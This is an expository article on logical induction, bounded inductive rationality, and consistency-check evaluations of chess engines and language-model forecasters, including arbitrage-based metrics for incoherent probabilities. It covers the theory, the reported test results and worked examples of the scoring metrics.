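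Suppose a system prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. The deductive process publishes a proof of the sentence on day 100. On day 99, the sentence is still false in some world consistent with what the process has published, and in that world the trader is down 49.50. From day 100 on, every ticket is worth 1 in every consistent world, so the trader is up 50 on day 100 and gains another 0.50 each day after that. Its net worth never falls below −49.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

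Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books. A market violates it only if it can go on losing money without end to a trader that a computer can run efficiently, so a single loss of 0.20, as in the Mars example, does not count. But the criterion is stricter in one respect. A Dutch book has to win in every outcome, while a trader can exploit a market without ever being sure of a profit, as long as its losses are capped in every world and its winnings keep growing in some of them.

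### Building the market

"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) shows how to construct, for any deductive process, a program whose prices meet the criterion. The program has no built-in mathematical insight and works by simulating the traders and looking for prices at which they can't win.

The first component sets prices against a single trader. Take any list of trial prices for the sentences in the trader's order, and adjust each price by the number of tickets the trader would buy at those prices, without letting it leave the range from 0 to 1:

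$$x_\varphi \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ x_\varphi + T_n(\varphi))\bigr).$$

This adjustment is continuous because the trader's trades vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a ticket only if it costs 1 and sells one only if it costs 0, so it gains nothing in any world. A program may not find this list exactly, but it can try rational prices until it finds some that limit the trader's gain on day $n$ to at most $2^{-n}$. The trader's total gain is then at most 1.

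The second component puts a trader on a budget of $b$ by scaling down its orders so that its net worth can't fall below $-b$ in any world in play. If the trader would never have lost that much, its orders stay the same.

The third component combines all the efficient traders into one firm. A program can list every possible trader by listing every computer program together with every polynomial time limit. The firm runs trader number $k$ with every budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and gives each version a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so the firm only ever has finitely many traders to run. The most that the firm can lose is

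$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2.$$

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. With a large enough budget, its orders would go through unchanged, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains. The rest of the firm could lose at most 2, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too. But the price setter works against the firm every day and holds its total gain to at most 1. So no efficient trader exploits the market. ∎

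The program is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, and offer them as a standard against which to compare practical methods. A logical inductor's price of 0.9 on a conjecture also need not reflect any argument for that conjecture. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which looks for ways to estimate mathematical quantities from the structure of an argument, points out that a logical inductor works by induction, giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

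### Why prices settle, and why they run ahead of proofs

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. To see why, suppose that some price both fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one ticket when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. To keep its orders continuous, it would buy a growing fraction of a ticket as the price fell from 0.45 to 0.40, and likewise sell a growing fraction as the price rose from 0.55 to 0.60. Each full cycle would earn at least 0.10.

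The trader must never hold more than one ticket. If it bought 10 tickets in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it would profit from every cycle, but its possible loss would grow without limit. It would then not count as exploiting the market. With at most one ticket, its possible loss stays below 1 while its profits keep growing. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price can't swing like this forever.

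A similar trader is the reason prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input $n$, it can be proved by running the program, which may take an enormous amount of time. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Each $\varphi_n$ is easy to write down, however long it takes to verify.

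1. The trader waits for a day $n$ on which the price of $\varphi_n$ is below 0.90, and buys one ticket.
2. It holds the ticket until the deductive process has settled the matter, however long that takes. To stay efficient, it checks for settlement with a limited amount of computing each day, and treats the ticket as open until a check succeeds.
3. The ticket is now worth 1 in every world in play, for a profit of at least 0.10, and the trader returns to step 1.

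The trader never has more than one open ticket. If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ were below 0.90 for infinitely many $n$, the trader would make more than 0.10 infinitely often and exploit the market. So from some day on, the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is at least 0.90, even if the proof will not appear for another billion days. The same is true of any other threshold below 1, such as 0.99.

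Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before checking it.

### The main properties

In the limit, the prices are coherent. The proof uses the Dutch books of de Finetti's theorem, one for each law of probability. If two sentences provably excluded each other and the price of "one or the other" stayed 0.01 away from the sum of their prices, a trader could make the same small Dutch book every day.

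The prices also become coherent early for patterns of statements that a program can write out quickly. In the example above, the prices of "the output on input $n$ is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" add up to nearly 1 by day $n$ once $n$ is large, even when the output is still unknown. If there are instead seven statements for each $n$, exactly three of which are true, their prices come to add up to about 3.

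Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose a program can efficiently generate a sequence of statements, one for each day, and each can eventually be proved or disproved from the axioms. Among the statements priced at about 0.8 on their own day, if the share that are true converges over time, it converges to about 0.8.

The share of true statements may never settle, though. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right price for each statement is 0.5. Each new block contains about nine tenths of all the statements so far, so the running share of truths keeps swinging between high and low. A system that gives 0.5 every time will look badly miscalibrated most of the time. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the running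 share keeps returning close to the price. Someone who grades a forecaster on many questions with a common cause faces the same difficulty.

A logical inductor learns the right frequency for facts that look random. A sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the share of true statements approaches $p$ in every subsequence that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that uses the market's own prices. For such a sequence, the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ approaches $p$. If remote digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, which the classical standard rules out.

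Finally, logical inductors are non-dogmatic. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price instead sank to 0. A trader with 1 to spend could buy one ticket when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would spend no more than 1 in total, but the number of tickets it held would grow without limit. Some world in play always makes the sentence true, and each ticket is worth 1 in that world, so the trader exploits the market even though it never collects any money.

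### Bettors who can wait

A logical inductor's prices have to be accurate in ways that coherence alone does not require, because its traders can hold their bets until they settle. Suppose that each day a system prices the statement that a new, remote binary digit of π is 1, along with the statement's negation. Assume that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, and that the system corrects each pair of prices as soon as an efficient program could have worked out the digit.

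| Prices for the digit being 1 and for its negation | Bettor's sure profit from one ticket of each kind | Can an efficient trader exploit them over time? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 every day | none | no |
| 0.9 and 0.1 every day | none | yes, by buying the second ticket and waiting |
| 0.6 and 0.6 every day | 0.20 | yes, by selling both tickets |
| 0.6 and 0.6 for a million days, then 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20, then none | no |

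Prices of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, so a bettor can't use them to guarantee a profit. But a trader can buy the ticket on the negation for 0.10, wait for the digit, and repeat. Half of these tickets pay 1, so the trader makes an average of 0.40 per ticket. Its losses stay bounded as long as it keeps only one ticket open at a time. The same strategy would exploit the system in the coin example that was certain of heads, even though no Dutch book could be made against it.

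So traders can exploit errors as well as contradictions, but only because the deductive process eventually supplies the answers. Without those answers, a trader facing prices of 0.9 and 0.1 can't reuse its money, because each open ticket adds another 0.10 to what it might lose. In logical induction, the connection between freedom from exploitation and accuracy therefore depends on settlement, which is a problem for a tester who wants to assess forecasts about 2070 today.

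### Statements that never settle

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the chosen axioms, so a bet on them never settles. Traders can still profit if the prices of such bets are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences, $\varphi$ and $\psi$, that are not provable individually, although "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is. The system prices them at 0.20 and 0.30, and a trader buys ten tickets on each, for 5 in total. Each ticket pays 1 if its sentence is true. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every world still considered possible, so the tickets are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the system keeps offering those prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase.

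This depends on valuing open tickets by what they are worth in the worlds in play. If only cash counted, and tickets paid only when a proof arrived, the trader would have spent 5 on tickets that never pay. A system could then safely price an undecidable sentence and its negation at 0.2 each, because nobody could be sure of a profit from buying both. Prices that were too high could still be exploited. At 0.6 each, a bettor could sell both tickets for 1.20 and owe at most 1, whether or not a proof ever came. Valuing tickets world by world makes prices that sum to less than 1 exploitable too, which restores the missing half of the addition law. A tester who scores the Mars book long before 2070 relies on the same convention.

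The criterion requires little beyond coherence for undecidable sentences. The limiting price must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and a further theorem keeps it away from both ends by a margin that is smaller for sentences that take a longer program to write out. Within those limits, a trader who thinks 0.7 is a better price than 0.2 cannot profit from a later proof, because no proof will settle the sentence.

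A logical inductor can even remain unsure forever about something true. For the program that only outputs 0, 1 or 2, it comes to price the claim about each single input near 1. But the general statement that the program does this on *every* input has no proof, so its price stays below 1 in the limit. Some philosophers have wanted a good reasoner to become certain of a generalization as it sees all the instances. Garrabrant and his co-authors note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. Mercier and colleagues prove a related result for arithmetic, that coherent prices which treated generalizations this way would have to match the truth exactly. Tarski's theorem on truth then implies that no formula of arithmetic, and therefore no program, can define such prices.

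### No finite test can decide

The last row of the table shows a further obstacle to using the criterion as a test. Over a million days of bad prices, the system loses 200,000 to a trader who sells one pair a day, but the loss is finite, so it does not count as exploitation. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, setting every price on day 23 to 0 would not change whether a market is a logical inductor.

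If a trader exploits one of the two markets, it can exploit the other by storing in its program the first market's prices for the days on which they differ, and reacting to those instead. After those days it places the same orders in both markets, and its gains or losses from the early days differ only by a fixed amount.

A tester sees only finitely many prices, and these can't settle whether a system meets the criterion. A system that sets nonsensical prices for a million days is still a logical inductor if it follows the construction above from then on. A system could also follow the construction for a million days and fail the criterion because it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever after.

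Frozen models fail the criterion, and no test is needed to show it. Suppose a model's weights never change and it always gives the same price for the same sentence, for every sentence of arithmetic. Its prices are already at their limit, so it could be a logical inductor only if they were coherent now. Mercier and his co-authors proved that no program can give coherent prices to every sentence of arithmetic. The criterion therefore can't help in choosing between frozen models, because even the best of them fails.

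Even if a system were guaranteed to be a logical inductor, its users could not work out when to trust it. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. Two searches run side by side would then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a threshold that the price fails to exceed after the calculated day, and it would succeed whenever the sentence is not a theorem, because non-dogmatism keeps the price of a non-theorem away from 1. One of the searches would always finish. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions,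 also notes that the theory lacks usable estimates of how much computation a logical inductor needs.

A tester can still use this set-up by giving a few trading programs a fixed budget, letting them trade against a model's prices until the questions are resolved, and reporting their winnings. The winnings would give some indication of the model's errors, but the theorems above would not apply to them, and the tester would need the answers to the questions to settle the bets.

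### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the same idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one contains a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision.

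The agent has to meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must test it from time to time by doing what it recommends. The agent can reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

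Suppose the agent chooses each day between a sure payment of $x$, which varies from day to day, and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x$. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually be at least $x$. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the digits are unpredictable, the ticket pays more than that on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually also be at least about 0.5. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, the agent has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. The only way to do that is to take the ticket when $x$ is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above.

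Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and keeps the reward that follows. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them try again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, whereas the logical induction program finds its prices by brute-force search.

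Immunity to Dutch books follows from this theory, whereas it was the starting point for logical induction. If one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently recognize that option, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that much. An agent that can always decline a bet therefore learns not to let anyone drain its money, though a bettor may profit while it learns. Oesterheld and his co-authors leave open whether a version of the theory could also provide the coherence of a logical inductor.

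"Logical Induction" also does not attempt a more ambitious theory, one that would give the odds for betting on a particular unproved conjecture after ten hours on a particular computer. It states that no such theory can exist. An agent that satisfies the paper's criterion must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of π, but it may give any odds on the first one it considers.

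## Contradictions in chess evaluations, sports forecasts and bail decisions

Logical induction assumes an endless run of prices and a steady supply of proofs. People who test actual systems have a finite number of answers, and sometimes nobody can grade any of them. This has been true of chess programs for years. They beat every human player, but when one rates a position as slightly better for White, no human is good enough to say whether it is right.

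In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made the first systematic proposal for evaluating models that are better at a task than the people judging them. They tested whether a model's answers to related questions were consistent in chess, forecasting and law.

Each of their consistency checks has two parts: a relation $P$ between inputs, which a person can verify, and a relation $Q$ between outputs. The check is valid if the true answers must stand in relation $Q$ whenever the inputs stand in relation $P$, even though nobody knows the true answers. A model $f$ passes if, for all inputs,

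$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

A team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving the group stage, at least one answer is wrong, but we can't tell which from this check.

Many such checks come from the laws of probability, and a bettor can make a Dutch book against any prices that fail one of these. But the outputs can also be chess evaluations, running times or verdicts, which are not prices a bettor could trade at.

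A single violation proves that the model has made an error, while a pass proves nothing about whether its answers are correct. A program that called every chess position a draw would pass all the chess checks below. Fluri and colleagues accordingly warn against ever treating a pass as a guarantee of safety. (With probabilities, a violation proves incoherence rather than error in the strict sense, since a forecast of 0.6 is not exactly true whatever happens.)

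Software engineers have long used a similar method called metamorphic testing, in which they change a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. A database should never return fewer results, for example, when someone loosens the conditions of a search. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presented a language for writing such rules for machine-learning models. One rule was that adding felonies to a defendant's record must not lower the predicted risk of reoffending. A neural network broke 7 of the 12 rules written for the reoffending dataset, and a decision tree broke 6. Fluri and colleagues added the focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, rather than merely laborious to find.

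### One chess position, two evaluations

The main system tested was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Four checks apply to these ratings.

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.
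- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, the pieces move the same way in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap set-ups and turns, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended moves.** The rating assumes best play by both sides, so it should hardly change after the move that Leela itself considers best.

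For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they randomly generated 200,000 of them for the board transformations, with four pieces on each side. The table shows the share of positions where two ratings that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 1 is the distance between a draw and a win.

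| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they can decide games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

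Leela examined 400 nodes, or steps of its search, for each evaluation in the table. Searching eight times as many nodes reduced failures on recommended moves only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy. In a comment on the LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, a chess player doubted that Leela was superhuman with so little search. The researchers replied with an estimate that a 2021 version had a rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes, higher than any human has reached, and the player largely conceded.

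A more serious objection is that some contradictions are harmless by-products of how chess programs work. In a separate 2023 study, Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported many similar contradictions in Stockfish, another leading program. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced them, but found far fewer when they used positions from real games and had the program search 20 half-moves ahead instead of 10. One cause they found is that Stockfish lists the legal moves in a different order after the board is flipped, and the order can change the result of a search that stops early. When they used the same order for both boards, over 95% of the discrepancies in random positions disappeared at the shallower depth, but only about 10% did at the greater depth. They call the behavior a feature, since correcting it would slow the program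 down without making it play better.

Fluri and colleagues' tests of Stockfish also suggest that consistency depends heavily on the amount of search. They tuned two versions to the same playing strength. The one with an older, hand-written evaluation was more consistent, but it needed about 50 times as many nodes to reach that strength. When they limited it to as many nodes as the newer version, it was no longer more consistent.

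Two different ratings of the same position can't both be correct, whatever caused the difference. The contradiction proves that there is an error, but not that the error is worth fixing.

### Searching for the worst cases

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare contradictions, so Fluri and colleagues also searched with a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random positions without pawns and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when they rotated the board 180 degrees. They created the next generation from the positions with the largest changes, by swapping pieces between positions and making small random alterations, such as moving a piece to another square. They restarted the process after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had covered 50,000 positions.

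When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of randomly sampled positions had a discrepancy above 0.75. The first breeding run raised this share to 0.09%, and two repeats gave 0.2% and 0.08%. These shares correspond to about 5 random positions and 40 to 100 bred ones, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But discrepancies above 0.05 were less common among bred positions (about 9%) than among random ones (15.0%).

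Access to a model's internals can make the search far more effective. In one of their legal tests, Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Each case was a list of facts, and they had GPT-3.5 reword one fact without changing its meaning. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. When they used the model's internals to find the fact it gave the most weight and reworded that one, the prediction flipped in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation and in 7% of the cases where it had predicted one.

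A failure rate therefore depends on the searcher's effort and aims as well as on the model, just as guaranteed profit depends on which statements the tester lists. A low failure rate after a casual search is weak evidence that the model is coherent. As models improve and contradictions become rarer, random questions may not reveal any, and the LessWrong post suggests using another model as the interrogator.

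### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For the forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several answers to each question. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | Material | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
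|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs of opposite questions | distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 104 questions in four wordings | largest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, each in five future years | $(1-\rho)/2$ | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | $\sqrt{\lvert P(A \mid B)P(B) - P(B \mid A)P(A)\rvert}$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

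The monotonicity questions concerned quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, which can't get slower. $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should be in, which is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is reversed. For Bayes' rule, the models estimated the probabilities of two events and of each event given the other. Multiplying either event's probability by the other's probability given that event should produce the same number, the probability that both happen.

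Chance variation explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times in identical words, 6% of the tests produced a strong violation, compared with about 30% when they used four different wordings.

Some failures had more to do with reading than with forecasting. GPT-3.5 often overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then gave the probability of the original event. A similar problem appears when language models evaluate chess positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 positions without pawns and a rotated version of each. No model rated the two versions within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models also rejected many of the rotated positions as illegal, often claiming that one side had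 two kings when each had exactly one.

To improve consistency, Fluri and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 to answer the opposite question first and make the two answers add up to 1. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to five extra failures and could be chance, but the improvement in negation showed no sign of carrying over to the other checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports better results from examining a forecaster's reasoning when reconciling its conflicting answers, with gains in both consistency and accuracy.

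The 2023 failure rates are out of date. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro still contradicted itself. It gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

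### Bail for a worse record

In the other legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to release 1,560 suspects on bail. Their records came from data that the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues made up ten others who differed only in their criminal records, five with worse records and five with better ones. For instance, they might add a prior conviction or turn a misdemeanor charge into a felony.

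At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers least random, the decisions on 78 suspects (5%) moved in the wrong direction for at least one of these variants. Only 10 of the 78 flipped between yes and no. In the rest, the model was undecided in one of its answers. The researchers think the rate was lower than in forecasting because each record contained only a few facts, so a simple rule was enough to give mostly consistent answers.

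This check relies on a moral premise as well as logic. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because an additional crime could conceivably lower the true risk, whereas releasing someone because of an additional crime would clearly be unfair. Few people would dispute that premise, but a violation proves an error only to those who accept it.

### Scores that don't add up

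In the forecasting results, a small contradiction can score higher on the Bayes' rule check than a larger one does on the negation check, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 was more than five times as bad at Bayes' rule as at negation. Suppose a model gives events A and B a probability of 0.5 each, A given B 0.8, and B given A 0.7. The two products that should be equal under Bayes' rule are 0.40 and 0.35, and the square root of their difference is 0.22, which counts as a strong violation. Moving each of the four answers by 0.02 would remove the contradiction. The Mars prices of 0.6 and 0.6 score exactly 0.20 on the negation check, just short of a strong violation, but each would have to move by 0.10.

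The monotonicity score depends only on the order of the forecasts. Forecasts in which the 100-meter record gets slower by a hundredth of a second each time score 1, the worst possible result, and so do forecasts in which it gets slower by a full second. The paraphrasing score can rise but not fall as the tester adds wordings. Comparing two models on the same check is still fair, but averaging one model's scores across checks would have no clear meaning. In a footnote to the LessWrong post, the researchers acknowledge that setting equivalent thresholds for different checks is "a design decision" and leave a principled solution to later work.

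Two of them co-wrote a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes the earlier scores as ad hoc and impossible to combine. The paper also objects that the negation score treats answers of 0.5 and 0.6 the same as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, since both sums differ from 1 by 0.10. In the second pair, the model gives a 1% chance to something that its other answer puts at 11%, which seems a much worse mistake. Guaranteed profit would at least have put negation and paraphrasing on one scale, but it also scores these two pairs the same, at 0.05. Paleka and colleagues replaced the separate scores with the arbitrage metric, which measures every violation as a bettor's profit.

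## Arbitrage against language models that forecast the news

Paleka and colleagues used the arbitrage metric to score language models' forecasts of news events. They chose events whose outcomes they knew but the models did not, so they could compare the scores with the models' accuracy.

### A market maker whose prices move

Until now, the bettor could trade any number of tickets at the system's stated price. A logarithmic market maker, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed for running prediction markets, starts at the stated price but raises it as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from $p$ to $p'$ ends up with a profit of

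$$\log p' - \log p \;\text{ if the statement is true,} \qquad \log(1-p') - \log(1-p) \;\text{ if it is false,}$$

where the logarithms are natural ones. Pushing up the price of a true statement makes money, and pushing up the price of a false one loses it.

When the Mars prices are 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor sells both tickets, and both prices fall. By the time they reach 0.5, the bettor has sold about 0.405 tickets of each kind at an average price of 0.55, collecting 0.446 in total. Only one kind pays out, which costs the bettor 0.405, so the sure profit is 0.041. Any further pair of tickets would sell for less than 1 and cost the bettor 1, so the bettor stops.

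The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee in this way on a group of related questions. With truth values $v_{ij}$ as before, the metric is

$$V(p) = \max_{p'}\;\min_j\;\sum_i \left[ v_{ij}\log\frac{p'_i}{p_i} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-p'_i}{1-p_i} \right].$$

For a statement priced at $a$ and its negation priced at $b$, there is an exact solution.

1. The bettor moves the two prices until they add up to 1, because otherwise another sure profit would remain. Call the final prices $x$ and $1-x$.
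2. If the statement is true, the total profit is $\log\frac{x}{a} + \log\frac{x}{1-b}$. If it is false, the total is $\log\frac{1-x}{1-a} + \log\frac{1-x}{b}$.
3. Raising $x$ increases the first total and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. They are equal when $\frac{x}{1-x} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)b}}$.
4. Putting this $x$ into either total gives

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

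For prices of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477, which add up to 0.9949 and give a metric of 0.010. For prices of 0.89 and 0.01, the roots are 0.9387 and 0.0332, which add up to 0.9718 and give a metric of 0.057. The second pair is therefore more than five times as bad as the first by the arbitrage metric, although the guaranteed profit is the same for both.

The same formula covers two other kinds of check. If a system gives two estimates $u$ and $w$ of the same probability, the metric is $-2\log\left(\sqrt{uw} + \sqrt{(1-u)(1-w)}\right)$. In the negation check, the estimates are $a$ and $1-b$. In a check that asks one question in two wordings, they are the two answers. In a check on conditional forecasts, one estimate is the forecast that two events will both happen, and the other is the forecast for the first event multiplied by the forecast for the second given the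 first. The market maker cancels a bet on the conditional question if the first event doesn't happen. For most of the other checks, Paleka and his co-authors find the best trades numerically.

A discrepancy one tenth as large gets about one hundredth of the score, so small discrepancies count for very little. Prices of 0.5 and 0.51, for example, score about 0.0001. Paleka and his co-authors wanted this tolerance because nobody would discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a group of forecasts as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more, roughly the score for giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

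Large discrepancies near certainty add a lot to the score, which has no upper limit. A system that assigns a probability of 0.99 to both a statement and its negation scores 3.2, as much as 300 pairs of forecasts at 0.5 and 0.6 combined. Because a few extreme answers can dominate a model's average, it helps to look at the share of failed checks as well.

### The frequentist metric

The second metric compares a model's contradictions with those that chance alone would produce. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it 400 times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. Each question gets fresh runs, so this forecaster's answers for a statement and its negation will not add up to exactly 1. The frequentist metric divides the discrepancy by a measure of how much the answers would vary by chance. For the negation check, it is

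$$\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}}.$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are probabilities of 0 or 1. Paleka and his co-authors set the threshold for failure at 0.129, which the imagined forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time.

| Prices of a statement and its negation | Guaranteed profit | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
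| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

Both new metrics are larger for a discrepancy near 0 or 1 than for the same discrepancy near 0.5. For the frequentist metric, this is because an event that almost never happens in the simulator occurs in nearly the same share of runs in every set. Doubling a small discrepancy doubles the frequentist metric but quadruples the arbitrage metric.

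### Ten checks

The ten checks cover the basic rules for combining probabilities. The examples below build on a pair of questions from the paper. Statement $A$ is that the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and $B$ is that Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028. For the one check that needs a third statement, $C$ is that Mexico will also adopt such a policy before 2028.

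| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Example of a question it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A) + p(\text{not }A) = 1$ | Will the US fail to pass the law before 2028? |
| Paraphrase | $p(A) = p(A')$, where $A'$ rewords $A$ | Will the law be on the US statute books by the end of 2027? |
| Consequence | $p(A) \le p(D)$, where $A$ implies $D$ | Will the US pass any federal law on AI before 2028? |
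| And | $p(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most the smaller of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$, and at least $p(A)+p(B)-1$ | Will both countries act? |
| Or | $p(A \text{ or } B)$ is at least the larger of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$, and at most $p(A)+p(B)$ | Will at least one of the two countries act? |
| And-or | $p(A) + p(B) = p(A \text{ or } B) + p(A \text{ and } B)$ | Both of the last two questions |
| But | $p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B \text{ but not } A)$ | Will Canada act without the US doing so? |
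| Conditional | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(A \text{ and } B)$ | If the US acts, will Canada? |
| Double conditional | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)\,p(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = p(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ | If the US and Canada both act, will Mexico? |
| Expected evidence | $p(A) = p(A \mid B)\,p(B) + p(A \mid \text{not }B)\,(1-p(B))$ | If Canada does not act, will the US? |

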